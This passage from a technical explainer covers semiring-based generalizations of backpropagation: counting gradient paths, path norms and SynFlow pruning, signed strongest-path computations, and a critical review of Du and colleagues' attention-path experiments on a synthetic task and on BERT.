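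The authors wrote the code to be readable and easy to extend rather than fast, and processing a single sentence could take several minutes on a small BERT. They also acknowledge that the method can't simply wrap around an existing model, because it needs access to the weights and the whole computation graph. They therefore encouraged the developers of the main frameworks to add support for semirings.

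The PyTorch developer proposed a middle course between writing a new library and rewriting every formula, which is to define a subclass of PyTorch's tensor type and change what operations do to it. According to PyTorch's documentation, one kind of override takes effect below the layer that records operations for differentiation, where it can intercept the basic operations that carry out the calculation. In the developer's example, multiplication works normally but addition returns the larger of the two values.

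The network runs forward on ordinary tensors. The user then starts the backward sweep with a 1 of the new type. Everything the sweep calculates then has that type too, so its additions become maxima. For $f(x) = x^2 + x$, the ordinary derivative is $2x + 1$, whereas the strongest path has weight $\max(2x, 1)$. At $x = 1$, the developer's program returned 3 for the derivative and 2 for the path weight, and at $x = 0.1$ it returned 1.2 and 1.

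This short program handles only addition, multiplication and one operation for copying values, and stops with an error at any other operation. A full version would need rules for matrix multiplication, the sums inside broadcasting, and any other operation the backward formulas use. The developer also warned that the new arithmetic must apply only to the chain rule, not to calculating the local derivatives.

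The two can be hard to separate. Softmax, which attention mechanisms use to turn scores into proportions, is a good example. If its outputs are $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and the values arriving from later nodes are $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the usual backward formula for the $i$-th score is

$$y_i \Big( g_i - \sum_j y_j g_j \Big)$$

The backward formula for softmax subtracts one quantity that depends on the arriving values from another, and a semiring has no subtraction. Replacing the formula's sum with a maximum wouldn't remove the subtraction. If softmax counts as one operation, a correct max-product version must first compute the local derivative of every output with respect to every score. For each score, it must then multiply the absolute value of each derivative by the value arriving at the corresponding output, and keep the largest product. Treating softmax as a series of exponentials, a sum and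 divisions would avoid the formula, but it would also change the paths. This can change the result, just as max-product gives different answers for $y = 2x$ and $y = x + x$.

The students had also considered hooks, which let a user's code run during PyTorch's backward pass. But PyTorch would still compute the ordinary gradients, so the program would do much of the work twice. They planned to reproduce some of the original results with the subclass and then apply the method to large language models such as Llama 2.

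### Related software

Two later projects have produced faster software for related problems. Maene and De Raedt, whose logical formulas appeared in the previous section, wrote a Rust library called Kompyle. Its forward pass already uses the semiring, so the local derivative of a product is the $\otimes$-product of all the other factors. Kompyle computes these derivatives without division, which many semirings lack, by multiplying the factors cumulatively from both ends. For $c_1 \otimes c_2 \otimes c_3$, the products from the left are $\bar{1}$, $c_1$ and $c_1 \otimes c_2$, and those from the right are $c_2 \otimes c_3$, $c_3$ and $\bar{1}$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives all three derivatives. This takes time proportional to the number of factors, whereas computing each derivative separately takes time proportional to the square of that number. On a benchmark of logical formulas,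 Kompyle was far faster than PyTorch.

In *Fast and General Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods*, Ondel Yang, Corro and colleagues (2026) describe their aim as the opposite of Du and colleagues'. They start from a function defined in a semiring, such as the total weight of all paths through a speech recognition model, and compute its ordinary derivatives to train the model.

| | Function computed in | Backward sweep in |
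|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ordinary arithmetic | the chosen semiring |
| Maene and De Raedt | the chosen semiring | the same semiring |
| Ondel Yang and colleagues | the chosen semiring | ordinary arithmetic |

The method applies when some invertible function $\mu$ turns $\oplus$ into ordinary addition, so that $\mu(x \oplus y) = \mu(x) + \mu(y)$. The derivative of a total $z = z_1 \oplus \dots \oplus z_n$ with respect to one term $z_i$ is then $\mu'(z_i) / \mu'(z)$. The program needs only the term and the total, and can discard the partial totals. In the log semiring, where $x \oplus y = \log(e^x + e^y)$ and $\otimes$ is addition, the derivative is $e^{z_i} / e^z$. Minimum and maximum have no such $\mu$, so the software counts ties and divides the derivative equally among the tied terms. For the minimum of 3, 5 and 3, the derivatives are ½, 0 and ½.

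This kind of derivative is also useful for gradient graphs. If we label each edge with $\log \lvert w \rvert$ and use the log semiring, the result is the log of the total absolute path weight. Its ordinary derivative with respect to one edge's label is the share of that total from paths through the edge. For $a \to c$ in the example, the share is 3/9, which matches the result of the two sweeps. The students in the PyTorch discussion wanted to do something similar with path statistics such as entropy, which they wanted to differentiate.

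Kompyle works on logical circuits, and Ondel Yang and colleagues tested their Julia packages on finite-state automata, the largest of which had millions of transitions. Both projects keep the semiring separate from the code that traverses the graph. Neither analyses a language model or extracts a gradient graph from a neural network, a step that the built-in formulas of the main frameworks make difficult.

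## Counting paths and measuring their length and total weight

The counting semiring gives every edge the value 1, which yields a count of 4 paths in the running example. This count does not depend on the local derivatives, so a network has the same number of paths for every input, both before and after training.

The path count includes paths with weight zero. A ReLU, $\max(0, u)$, has local derivative 0 when $u$ is negative, so every path through it contributes nothing to the gradient. A different lift excludes these paths by assigning 0 to edges whose local derivative is 0 and 1 to all others, which makes the count depend on the input.

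The number of paths is a property of the architecture, so it is mainly useful for interpreting other statistics. If the strongest path holds 30% of the total absolute path weight, it has barely more than an equal share when there are four paths, but 300 million times an equal share when there are a billion. Path entropy should also be interpreted relative to the number of paths, because its maximum is the logarithm of that number.

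Path counts can overflow the usual 32-bit floating-point format, whose largest value is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Thirteen fully connected layers of 1,000 nodes already give $10^{39}$ paths between one input and one output. The sweep can avoid this by using exact integers or logarithms.

### Path lengths

The sweep also counts paths by length if we label each edge with a variable $z$ instead of 1, and add and multiply polynomials. A path with $k$ edges then has weight $z^k$, so the coefficient of $z^k$ in the result is the number of paths of that length. The running example gives $4z^3$, because all four paths have three edges. Setting $z = 1$ gives the total number of paths.

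This is more interesting for residual networks, where path lengths vary. A residual network is a chain of blocks, and each block adds the output of a module, which is a short series of layers, to the block's own input:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

There are two ways through a block: the module $f_i$, or the skip connection, which passes the input on unchanged. To count only modules, we label the skip connection 1 and the module $z$. Each block then contributes a factor of $1 + z$, and $n$ blocks give

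$$(1 + z)^n = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} z^k$$

Three blocks give $1 + 3z + 3z^2 + z^3$, or eight paths. In general, $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths with binomially distributed lengths, so most paths go through about half of the modules. Each of these component paths groups together all the paths between individual nodes inside its modules.

Other ways of connecting the layers give other polynomials. *Forecasting West Nile virus with deep graph encoders* (2025) connects the network's first embedding directly to every later layer. This leaves one path of each length, so the polynomial for $L$ layers is $z + z^2 + \dots + z^L$. These connections were meant to give short paths more influence, because networks of this kind get worse as they get deeper.

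### Residual networks as collections of short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, used path lengths to explain why residual networks made it practical to train more than a hundred layers. Their main network, which classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, had 54 modules and $2^{54}$ paths, about 18 quadrillion. More than 95% of these paths go through 19 to 35 modules.

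*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* measured how much gradient paths of different lengths carry. It ran images forward through the whole network, then restricted the backward pass to a single path. For a path of length $k$, it sent the gradient through $k$ randomly chosen modules and used only the skip connection in all the remaining blocks. It repeated this measurement 1,000 times for each length. The size of the gradient that reached the input fell roughly exponentially with path length. Multiplying the average size at each length by the number of paths of that length showed that almost all of the gradient came from paths with 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

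This result follows from the length polynomial under the simple assumption that each module passes on a quarter as much gradient as the skip connection beside it. The polynomial is then $(1 + z/4)^{54}$. Its coefficients are still proportional to a binomial distribution, but the mean is 10.8 modules instead of 27, and lengths from 5 to 17 account for 97.5% of the sum of all the coefficients.

*The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) cites Veit and colleagues for an "effective depth" equal to the unweighted average length of all paths. For the 54-module network, this average is 27, far above the lengths of the paths that carry most of the gradient.

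Veit and colleagues also trained a network from scratch using a random 23 of its 54 modules for each training batch, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error rate of 5.96% was not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%, so the long paths are not necessary for training.

Other experiments changed the network after training. Deleting a module replaces one factor of $1 + z$ with 1 and so removes half the paths. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting a module had no noticeable effect unless the module was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting ten modules left a thousandth of the paths (the paper gives a millionth, but $2^{44}/2^{54}$ is about 0.001), and the error rate was only around 20%. Deleting twenty made the error much worse. Swapping random pairs of modules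 also raised the error gradually.

Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models and can lose some of them without failing. In the published NIPS 2016 reviews, one reviewer objected that expanding the network's output into $2^n$ terms is exact only if the modules are linear. This objection doesn't apply to the gradient, which another reviewer recognised as a true sum over paths.

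The other objection was that deletion may do little damage because each module's output is small compared with the running sum. The reviewer had confirmed this in experiments on deep residual networks. Path counts can't show whether this explanation is right. After ten deletions, 34% of the paths with five modules survive, but only 1.5% of those with seventeen. So the network loses most of its short paths as well, which is compatible with either explanation.

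### Later work on residual networks

If short paths account for most of a deep network's performance, a shallow network with many parallel modules should perform about as well. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested this with a 14-layer network that had ten parallel modules per block and as many parameters as a 110-layer network. Its error rate was 6.42%, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the deep network. An 8-layer network did worse, at 7.37%, so depth still had some value. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) added that the ensemble of paths changes during training.

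Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, gave the expansion that the reviewer had found missing. If $\lambda$ scales the output of every module and $h$ is the input to the first block, the output of the last block is

$$h + \lambda \sum_i F_i(h) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(h)\, F_i(h) + \dots$$

The second-order terms apply the derivative of module $j$, rather than module $j$ itself, to the output of module $i$. There are at least $\binom{n}{k}$ terms at order $k$, so the output can grow very rapidly with depth. Dherin and Munn argue that this is why deep networks have needed normalization layers, which rescale the values inside the network. With $\lambda = 1/n$, the length polynomial becomes $(1 + z/n)^n$, and its value at $z = 1$ stays below 2.72 at any depth. This scaling let them train networks with thousands of layers without normalization, but with some loss of accuracy.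 Setting $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ recovered much or all of the lost accuracy.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are also residual networks, and the deletion results largely carry over to them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting the first layer did serious damage, while deleting any other barely affected predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy. *No Free Swap* (2026) found that swapping neighbouring layers in GPT-2 Medium had little effect for 22 of the 23 pairs, but swapping the first two layers changed the predictions drastically.

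Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) explain in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* why a related kind of evidence doesn't show that most layers do nothing useful. They measured how similar a model's internal states are from layer to layer and converted the result into an effective number of layers. For models with 32 to 64 layers, this number was only between 1.15 and 2.30. But each layer adds to a running sum, which makes successive states similar whatever the layers contribute. Even if the contributions of $L$ layers were unrelated, the measure would be $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2. Fifteen of their sixteen models scored lower than this, largely because the layers' contributions were correlated.

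### Total absolute weight and cancellation

The measurements of gradient by path length added up sizes, so contributions in opposite directions counted in full. The total absolute path weight does the same for paths between individual nodes:

$$Z = \sum_{p} \lvert w(p) \rvert$$

Running ordinary backpropagation with every local derivative replaced by its absolute value gives $Z$, the sum of the paths' absolute weights. In the running example, $Z$ is 4 at $a$, 5 at $b$ and 9 at $x$. Du and colleagues use $Z$ to turn path weights into the probabilities needed to calculate path entropy.

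The cancellation ratio, the absolute value of the gradient divided by $Z$, measures how much the paths cancel. It is 1 if all the non-zero path weights have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. Here it is 7/9, or about 0.78. From $Z$ and the gradient, we can also recover the total of the positive weights, (9 + 7)/2 = 8, and the absolute total of the negative weights, (9 − 7)/2 = 1. The same sweeps give the ratio at every node, which shows where the cancellation arises. It is 4/4 at $a$ but only 3/5 at $b$.

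In the first section's example of 1,000 paths of weight 1 and 993 of weight −1, the ratio is about 0.0035. Large networks can produce ratios this small by chance. If $N$ paths have weights of equal magnitude and random, independent signs, their sum is typically about $\sqrt{N}$ times that magnitude, so the ratio is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a billion paths, that is roughly 1 in 32,000. Real paths share edges and have unequal weights, so this is only a rough guide, but a ratio of 0.01 in a large network could mean that the paths cancel far less than they would by chance.

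### Path norms

We can run the same calculation on a network's parameters instead of its local derivatives. We label each edge with the weight that multiplies the value passing along it. The path norm is the sum, over all paths from any input to any output, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along each path. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, introduced a penalty of this kind to limit how complex a network can become, and showed that it is equivalent to limiting the weights that enter each unit. According to *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (2018), later work used the path norm to design a training method, Path-SGD.

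For any input to a ReLU network, each ReLU either passes its value on unchanged or blocks it. A path's weight in the gradient graph is therefore the product of its parameters if every ReLU along it is active, and zero otherwise. So $Z$ can never exceed the path norm, which is calculated as if all paths were active at once.

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended path norms to most image networks, but not to attention and therefore not to transformers. To compute the norm, every parameter is replaced with its absolute value, and every operation that selects the largest of several values is replaced with a plain sum. The norm is then the sum of the outputs from a single forward pass with every input set to 1.

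They then tested whether the path norm gives a useful upper limit on the generalization error, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on training data. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the limit would be informative only if the path norm were about 10 or less, but it was $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. For deeper networks, the path norm was too large to store as a 32-bit floating-point number.

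Gonon and colleagues also report the square root of the sum of squared path weights, which was 250 for ResNet-18. If all paths had equal weight, it would take about $3 \times 10^{55}$ of them to produce both this value and the total absolute weight. The corresponding fourth-power norm was 0.0000072, so no single path can weigh more than that. The total absolute weight in the parameters is therefore spread over a very large number of paths. We can't infer from this how the gradient for one image is distributed, because many of these paths are inactive for any given image.

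Removing parameters in 19 rounds reduced the path norm to about $10^{17}$, and for the first 11 rounds the smaller networks were more accurate than the original. The path norm has had mixed results as a way to compare networks. Gonon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it tended to rise with the generalization error, but less reliably when the networks differed in depth. They found no clear trend with the amount of training data.

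Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained an informative limit by measuring how far the parameters move during training. For a network with one hidden layer, their version is

$$\sum_{j,k} \lvert v_{kj} \rvert \, \lVert \mathbf{w}_j - \mathbf{w}_j^{(0)} \rVert$$

where $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds the weights into hidden unit $j$, $\mathbf{w}_j^{(0)}$ holds their values before training, and $v_{kj}$ is the weight from that unit to output $k$. The resulting limit on the generalization error was below 1 even for networks with far more parameters than training examples.

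Path weights also limit how much a network's output can change when its parameters change. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proved that if no parameter changes sign, the change in the output is at most the sum of the absolute changes in all path weights, multiplied by the larger of 1 and the largest absolute input value. Setting one parameter to zero removes exactly the paths through it, so the sum is then the total absolute weight of those paths.

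### SynFlow

*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) had already used this quantity to decide which parameters to remove before training. Its method, SynFlow, scores each parameter by the total absolute weight of all paths through it. One forward and one backward pass give every score, without any training data.

If we treat the edge labels of the running example as parameters, the scores are:

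| Layer | Scores | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ to $a$ and $b$ | 4, 5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| $a$ and $b$ to $c$ and $d$ | 3, 1, 1, 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| $c$ and $d$ to $y$ | 4, 5 | 9 | 4.5 |

Every path crosses each layer once, so each layer's scores add up to $Z$. A layer with more parameters therefore has a lower average score. If we calculate the scores once and remove the parameters with the lowest scores, the largest layer loses the most parameters and may lose them all, which cuts every path. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer-collapse and found that it also affected earlier pruning methods.

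They solve this by removing a few parameters at a time and recalculating the scores. In the example, removing the two parameters with score 1 reduces $Z$ to 7. Each layer then has two parameters with an average score of 3.5, so the middle layer is no longer at a disadvantage. They proved that pruning in small enough steps avoids layer-collapse whenever possible, and used 100 steps in practice. Across 12 combinations of networks and image datasets, SynFlow gave the most accurate networks when fewer than about one parameter in thirty remained. With more parameters left, it was competitive, but two methods that use training data sometimes did better.

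The scores were much more useful for setting how many parameters to keep in each layer than for identifying which ones matter. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) randomly shuffled SynFlow's choices within each layer, which preserved the number of parameters kept there but destroyed the selected paths. Accuracy did not fall, and in two residual networks pruned to extreme levels it improved. SynFlow had tended to remove entire neurons, and shuffling spread the remaining parameters over more neurons. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling the choices or drawing new initial values barely changed the distribution of the remaining weights in each layer.

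## The strongest path

The total absolute weight $Z$ covers all the paths at once. The max-product semiring finds the largest single contribution to it. Its elements are the non-negative numbers, with maximum in place of addition. If each edge carries the absolute value of its local derivative, the backward sweep returns

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(i,N)} \; \prod_{(j,k) \in p} \left\lvert \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial v_j} \right\rvert$$

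In the running example this is 4, the weight of the path through $b$ and $d$. The distributive law holds because multiplying two numbers by the same non-negative factor never reverses their order, so $w \times \max(p, q) = \max(wp, wq)$. No edge further back can therefore make a worse continuation better than the best one, so the sweep can keep only the best continuation at each node.

Goodman's parsers multiplied probabilities, so they needed only numbers from 0 to 1. Local derivatives are often larger than 1. As Vieira notes, a cycle whose weights multiply to more than 1 would make the maximum infinite, but computation graphs have no cycles.

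### Logarithms and back-pointers

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and leaves the ranking of the paths unchanged. The result is the tropical semiring, with maximum as $\oplus$ and addition as $\otimes$. Each edge has the value $\log \lvert w \rvert$, where $w$ is its derivative. An edge with derivative 0, such as one into an inactive ReLU, has the value $-\infty$, and so does every path through it.

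Logarithms help avoid underflow on long paths. Fifty edges with derivative 0.1 give a path weight of $10^{-50}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. Its logarithm is about −115, which the same format can represent. Some authors label each edge with $-\log \lvert w \rvert$ and use minimum instead of maximum. With these labels as lengths, the strongest path is the shortest one.

The sweep returns a number, but we usually want the path as well. To recover it, each node stores a back-pointer to the next node on its best continuation:

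| Node | Tropical value | Back-pointer |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 0 | none |
| $c$ | 0 | $y$ |
| $d$ | 0 | $y$ |
| $a$ | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | $c$ |
| $b$ | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | $d$ |
| $x$ | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | $b$ |

Following the pointers from $x$ gives $x \to b \to d \to y$, taking one step per edge. Vieira describes how to make the pointers part of the semiring itself by using tuples and comparing them first by weight, then by a tie-breaking rule.

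*Analyzing Neural Networks with Gradient Tracing*, an earlier set of student slides by DuSell, describes the same sweep with absolute values and back-pointers. The aim was to find the path that carries the most gradient during training and see which components of the network it crosses. DuSell compared the change of semiring to the step from the forward algorithm for hidden Markov models to the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of tags. Tracing and backpropagation both take time proportional to the size of the graph, but DuSell still found tracing computationally demanding by comparison.

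### Negative derivatives

Du and colleagues define the top path without absolute values, as the path with the most positive effect on the output. They give the max-product semiring as all the real numbers together with $\infty$ and $-\infty$. This isn't a semiring, because the distributive law fails:

$$-1 \times \max(1, 2) = -2 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \max(-1 \times 1,\; -1 \times 2) = -1$$

The law for the zero element fails too. The neutral value for maximum is now $-\infty$. Any path containing it should have the product $-\infty$, but $-1 \times (-\infty) = \infty$.

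This failure occurs in the running example. At $b$, a sweep with signed derivatives compares the continuation through $c$, with weight 1, and the one through $d$, with weight −4, and keeps 1. But the edge from $x$ to $b$ has derivative −1, which would have turned the −4 into 4. At $x$ the sweep therefore compares 3 with −1 and returns 3, although the top path, through $b$ and $d$, has weight 4.

The mistake can't be detected from the output alone, since 3 is the weight of a real path. The error can also be any size. If the derivative on $b \to d$ were 400, the top path would have weight 400, and the sweep would still return 3. The short program in *Implementing Generalized Backpropagation* replaces addition with a plain maximum and doesn't guard against this error. It gave correct results on its two test inputs because all their local derivatives were positive.

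Du and colleagues' own implementation does handle signs, as an appendix to their paper explains. Each node stores its most positive value and its most negative value, with a back-pointer for each. A positive edge multiplies both values by its derivative. A negative edge does the same and also swaps them, so the most negative value becomes the most positive. Where several edges leave a node, the node keeps the largest of the positive candidates and the smallest of the negative ones. Starting both values at 1 gives:

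| Node | Plain signed maximum | Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $d$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $a$ | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| $x$ | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The column names are loose. Both paths from $a$ have positive weights, so its "most negative" value is simply the smaller one, 1.

The sign of each edge also determines which back-pointer to follow next. The 4 at $x$ comes from the most negative value at $b$, so the next step must follow the pointer stored with that value, which leads to $d$. The pointer stored with the most positive value at $b$ leads to $c$ and would give a path of weight −1.

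### Why the repair works

Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order, so the largest value after a negative edge comes from the smallest value before it. Each node therefore needs to store two numbers, the largest value and the smallest.

The repaired version is a semiring whose elements are intervals, with the two values as the ends. The operation $\oplus$ returns the smallest interval that contains both arguments. The operation $\otimes$ multiplies each end of one interval by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest of the four products. An edge with derivative $w$ is the interval from $w$ to $w$, and the zero element is the empty interval.

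Merging two intervals and then multiplying the result by a third interval gives the same answer as multiplying each by the third and then merging, so the distributive law holds. This is because the extreme products come from the ends of the intervals, and each end of the merged interval is an end of one of the originals. Vieira's catalogue includes a similar semiring, of convex sets, which merges two sets in the same way but adds their elements instead of multiplying them.

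Mathematicians who study tropical algebra have a slightly different solution. Akian, Allamigeon and colleagues (2023), in *Signed Tropicalization of Polar Cones*, use pairs with one entry for the positive part and one for the negative part. In ordinary numbers instead of logarithms, their multiplication is

$$(p^+, p^-) \otimes (q^+, q^-) = \big(\max(p^+ q^+,\, p^- q^-),\; \max(p^+ q^-,\, p^- q^+)\big)$$

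This is the rule of signs, where two factors with the same sign make a positive path and two with opposite signs make a negative path. An edge with derivative −3 becomes the pair (0, 3), and multiplying by it swaps the entries and triples them. All the entries are non-negative, so the distributive law follows from the one for ordinary max-product. At $x$ the pair is (4, 1), so the strongest positive path has weight 4 and the strongest negative path has weight −1.

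The two solutions differ when every path has a negative weight. The interval's maximum is then the least negative weight, as Du and colleagues' definition requires. The pair's positive entry is 0, which means no positive path exists.

### What absolute values change

Du and colleagues mention a variant that avoids the sign problem by taking absolute values of all the derivatives. However, it finds the path with the largest effect in either direction, whereas the signed version finds the path that most increases the output when the starting node increases.

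From $x$, both versions select the path through $b$ and $d$. But from $b$, the signed version selects the path through $c$, with weight 1, while the absolute version selects the one through $d$, with weight −4.

The signed answer also depends on the sign of the output. If we analyse $-y$ instead of $y$, the four paths from $x$ have weights −3, −1, 1 and −4. The most positive path now goes through $b$ and $c$ and is one of the two weakest in absolute value. This matters in experiments where the output is the difference between the scores of two answers, because subtracting in the other order can change the signed top path but not the absolute one.

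A signed sweep can answer both questions. Akian and colleagues point out that taking the larger entry of a pair is compatible with both operations, so we get the same result whether we take absolute values at the beginning or at the end. At $b$, the pair (1, 4) includes the strongest positive path, and its larger entry, 4, is the strongest path overall.

Storing only the value with the larger magnitude, along with its sign, works unless a positive path and a negative path tie. If ties go to the positive value, the distributive law fails again. Merging 4 with −4 gives 4, and multiplying by −1 then gives −4, but multiplying first gives −4 and 4, which merge to 4. Akian, Gaubert and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Properties of Positive Definite Matrices over Symmetrized Tropical Algebras*, describe a semiring that avoids this with a third kind of element, called balanced, for positive and negative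 parts of equal size. A balanced element acts as a zero but keeps its magnitude, so only a stronger path can replace it.

### The *k* strongest paths

To find the $k$ strongest paths instead of one, we can adapt Goodman's Viterbi-n-best semiring. Each node stores a sorted list of up to $k$ weights, and merging or multiplying lists keeps only the $k$ largest results. Goodman's 1998 thesis, *Parsing Inside-Out*, proves that the parsing version is a semiring.

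In the running example, with $k = 2$ and absolute values, the list at $a$ is (3, 1) and the list at $b$ is (4, 1). Both edges from $x$ have absolute derivative 1, so the list at $x$ keeps the two largest values from these lists, (4, 3). Each back-pointer must now record a position in the next node's list as well as the node itself.

The method is correct because a path can be among the $k$ strongest from $x$ only if the rest of it is among the $k$ strongest from the next node. Otherwise, $k$ better continuations would give $k$ better paths from $x$. This argument assumes that multiplication preserves order, so it fails for negative numbers. As with the single maximum, the fix is to store the $k$ most positive and $k$ most negative values at each node and swap the two lists when an edge is negative.

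An edge in the gradient graph is a list with one entry, so processing it means scaling and merging lists of length $k$. Time and memory grow in proportion to $k$. Vieira describes a lazy version from parsing, which computes further entries only when they are needed and doesn't require choosing $k$ in advance. The lazy version can be much faster because many of the lists never contribute to the final answer.

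Comparing the $k$-best list with the total absolute weight, $Z$, shows how much of the total the listed paths cover. In the example, $Z$ is 9, so the strongest path accounts for 44% of it and the two strongest for 78%. In a large network, however, the list may cover very little of the total, and it may be repetitive. In a network with ten fully connected layers of 1,000 nodes, 9,990 paths differ from the top path at exactly one node, and these could fill a long list without revealing a second, separate route. Du and colleagues left the $k$-best semiring for future work.

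### A test on a synthetic task

Du and colleagues ran two experiments with the single strongest path, both on self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each token has a list of numbers called its hidden state, from which the layer computes three more lists: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens, uses softmax to turn the resulting scores into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. A skip connection then adds the token's own hidden state to the result. The hidden state therefore feeds four branches (query, key, value and skip connection), and Du and colleagues examined which one the strongest path takes.

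They first designed a task, FirstTokenRepeatedOnce, for which they could predict the answer. The input is a sequence of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 20. The first number appears at most once more, and the label is "true" if it does. They generated 10,000 sequences and trained a transformer with one layer, a hidden state of 16 numbers and two attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. The transformer reached 100% accuracy on validation data.

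To solve the task, a network must compare the first token with all the others, and it uses queries and keys to make comparisons. Du and colleagues therefore expected the strongest path from the first token to go through its query, and the strongest paths from the other tokens to go through their keys. They also expected the repeated token's key to have an especially high value. The results matched all these predictions, and the repeated token's key had the highest value of any branch of any token.

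This is encouraging, because the max-product values could have contradicted the predictions. But Du and colleagues compared the values only with their own expectation of how the network works. They could have tested how it actually works by intervening on it, for example by replacing the repeated token's key with that of an unrelated token and checking whether the network's answer changed from "true" to "false". Without such a test, the result supports a weaker claim than the abstract's claim that gradient flow through a component reflects its importance to a prediction. Du and colleagues themselves warn that wrong expectations can lead people to misread gradient paths.

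### Subject-verb agreement in BERT

The second experiment used a version of BERT with six layers and eight attention heads. The task was to choose the right form of a hidden verb. In a sentence that begins "all the other albums produced by this band", the next verb should be "have" rather than "has", because the subject is "albums". "Band" is an attractor, a noun that comes before the verb but differs from the subject in number. Every sentence in the dataset has at least one attractor.

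Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentences and kept the 670 in which BERT represents the subject and each attractor as a single token. They used the difference between the log probabilities of the correct and incorrect verb forms as the output. For each layer, they averaged the max-product values of the four branches over the sentences.

| Starting token | Layers 1 to 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | mostly the skip connection | only self-attention, with 76% through the keys |
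| Attractors | similar to subjects | only self-attention, mainly through the keys, but with smaller values than for subjects |
| All tokens | mostly the skip connection | mostly the skip connection, with the rest split more evenly between keys and values |

Du and colleagues suggest that the keys matter because the model uses them to compute how much attention the hidden verb's position gives each noun. They also note that the pattern across layers agrees with earlier work on influence paths in BERT.

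Part of the result for the last layer follows from BERT's architecture. BERT predicts the masked verb from the final state at the verb's position. In the last layer, the subject's skip connection and query affect only the final state at the subject's position, which the prediction doesn't use. The subject can therefore influence the prediction there only through its key and value, whatever BERT has learned. The verb's position can still use the skip connection, which would explain why the average over all tokens looks different. The same constraint would apply to the synthetic task if the network's answer were computed from the final state at the first token's position.

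The experiment does show that the trained network's strongest paths favour keys over values. The 76% describes only these paths, since the sweep discards all the others, so it is not the keys' share of the total absolute path weight. It also doesn't show that the keys carry information to the verb's position about whether the subject is plural. Keys determine the proportions in which that position mixes the values, so a strong path through them means that the prediction is sensitive to those proportions.

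The preference for skip connections in the earlier layers is also hard to interpret. A skip connection carries each number in the hidden state along a single edge with derivative 1. In the key branch, the same number contributes to all 512 entries of the token's key, 64 in each head. Suppose each of these 512 routes had a weight of 0.01. Their weights would add up to 5.12, compared with 1 for the skip connection, but the max-product sweep would still choose the skip connection because it compares routes individually. A top component path, which treats each branch as a unit, could go through the key branch instead.

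### Weaker paths and cancelling paths

This problem arises wherever there are many weaker paths alongside one strong path. A path of weight 1 is the top path whether it is the only path or there are also 1,000 paths of weight 0.9. In the second case it accounts for only 0.11% of the total absolute weight. Computing $Z$ in a second sweep distinguishes the two cases.

Another path can also nearly cancel the top path. Suppose a head's softmax gives one token a proportion of $y = 0.99$. The derivative of this proportion with respect to the token's score is $y(1 - y) = 0.0099$. If the computation graph builds softmax from exponentials, a sum and divisions, two paths lead from the score to the proportion. The path through the numerator has weight $y = 0.99$, and the path through the sum in the denominator has weight $-y^2 \approx -0.98$. The max-product sweep returns 0.99, a hundred times the actual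 derivative, so it greatly overstates how much a small change in the score affects the proportion.

Storing the most negative value helps here, because the −0.98 appears next to the 0.99, but it doesn't help when the cancellation comes from many paths. For example, a path of weight 4 and a hundred paths of weight −0.04 add up to zero, but the most negative path has a weight of only −0.04. The cancellation ratio is 0/8 = 0, which does show the cancellation.

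A small change in the input can also change the top path. For $f(x) = x^2 + x$, the path through the square has weight $2x$ and the direct path has weight 1. The direct path is stronger at $x = 0.49$ (1 against 0.98), but the path through the square is stronger at $x = 0.51$ (1.02 against 1), even though the gradient has risen only from 1.98 to 2.02. In a network with many nearly equal paths, two similar sentences can therefore have different top paths. Du and colleagues' averages describe branches rather than complete paths, so they don't show whether any particular path recurs across sentences.

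## Tropical algebra and the shape of ReLU networks

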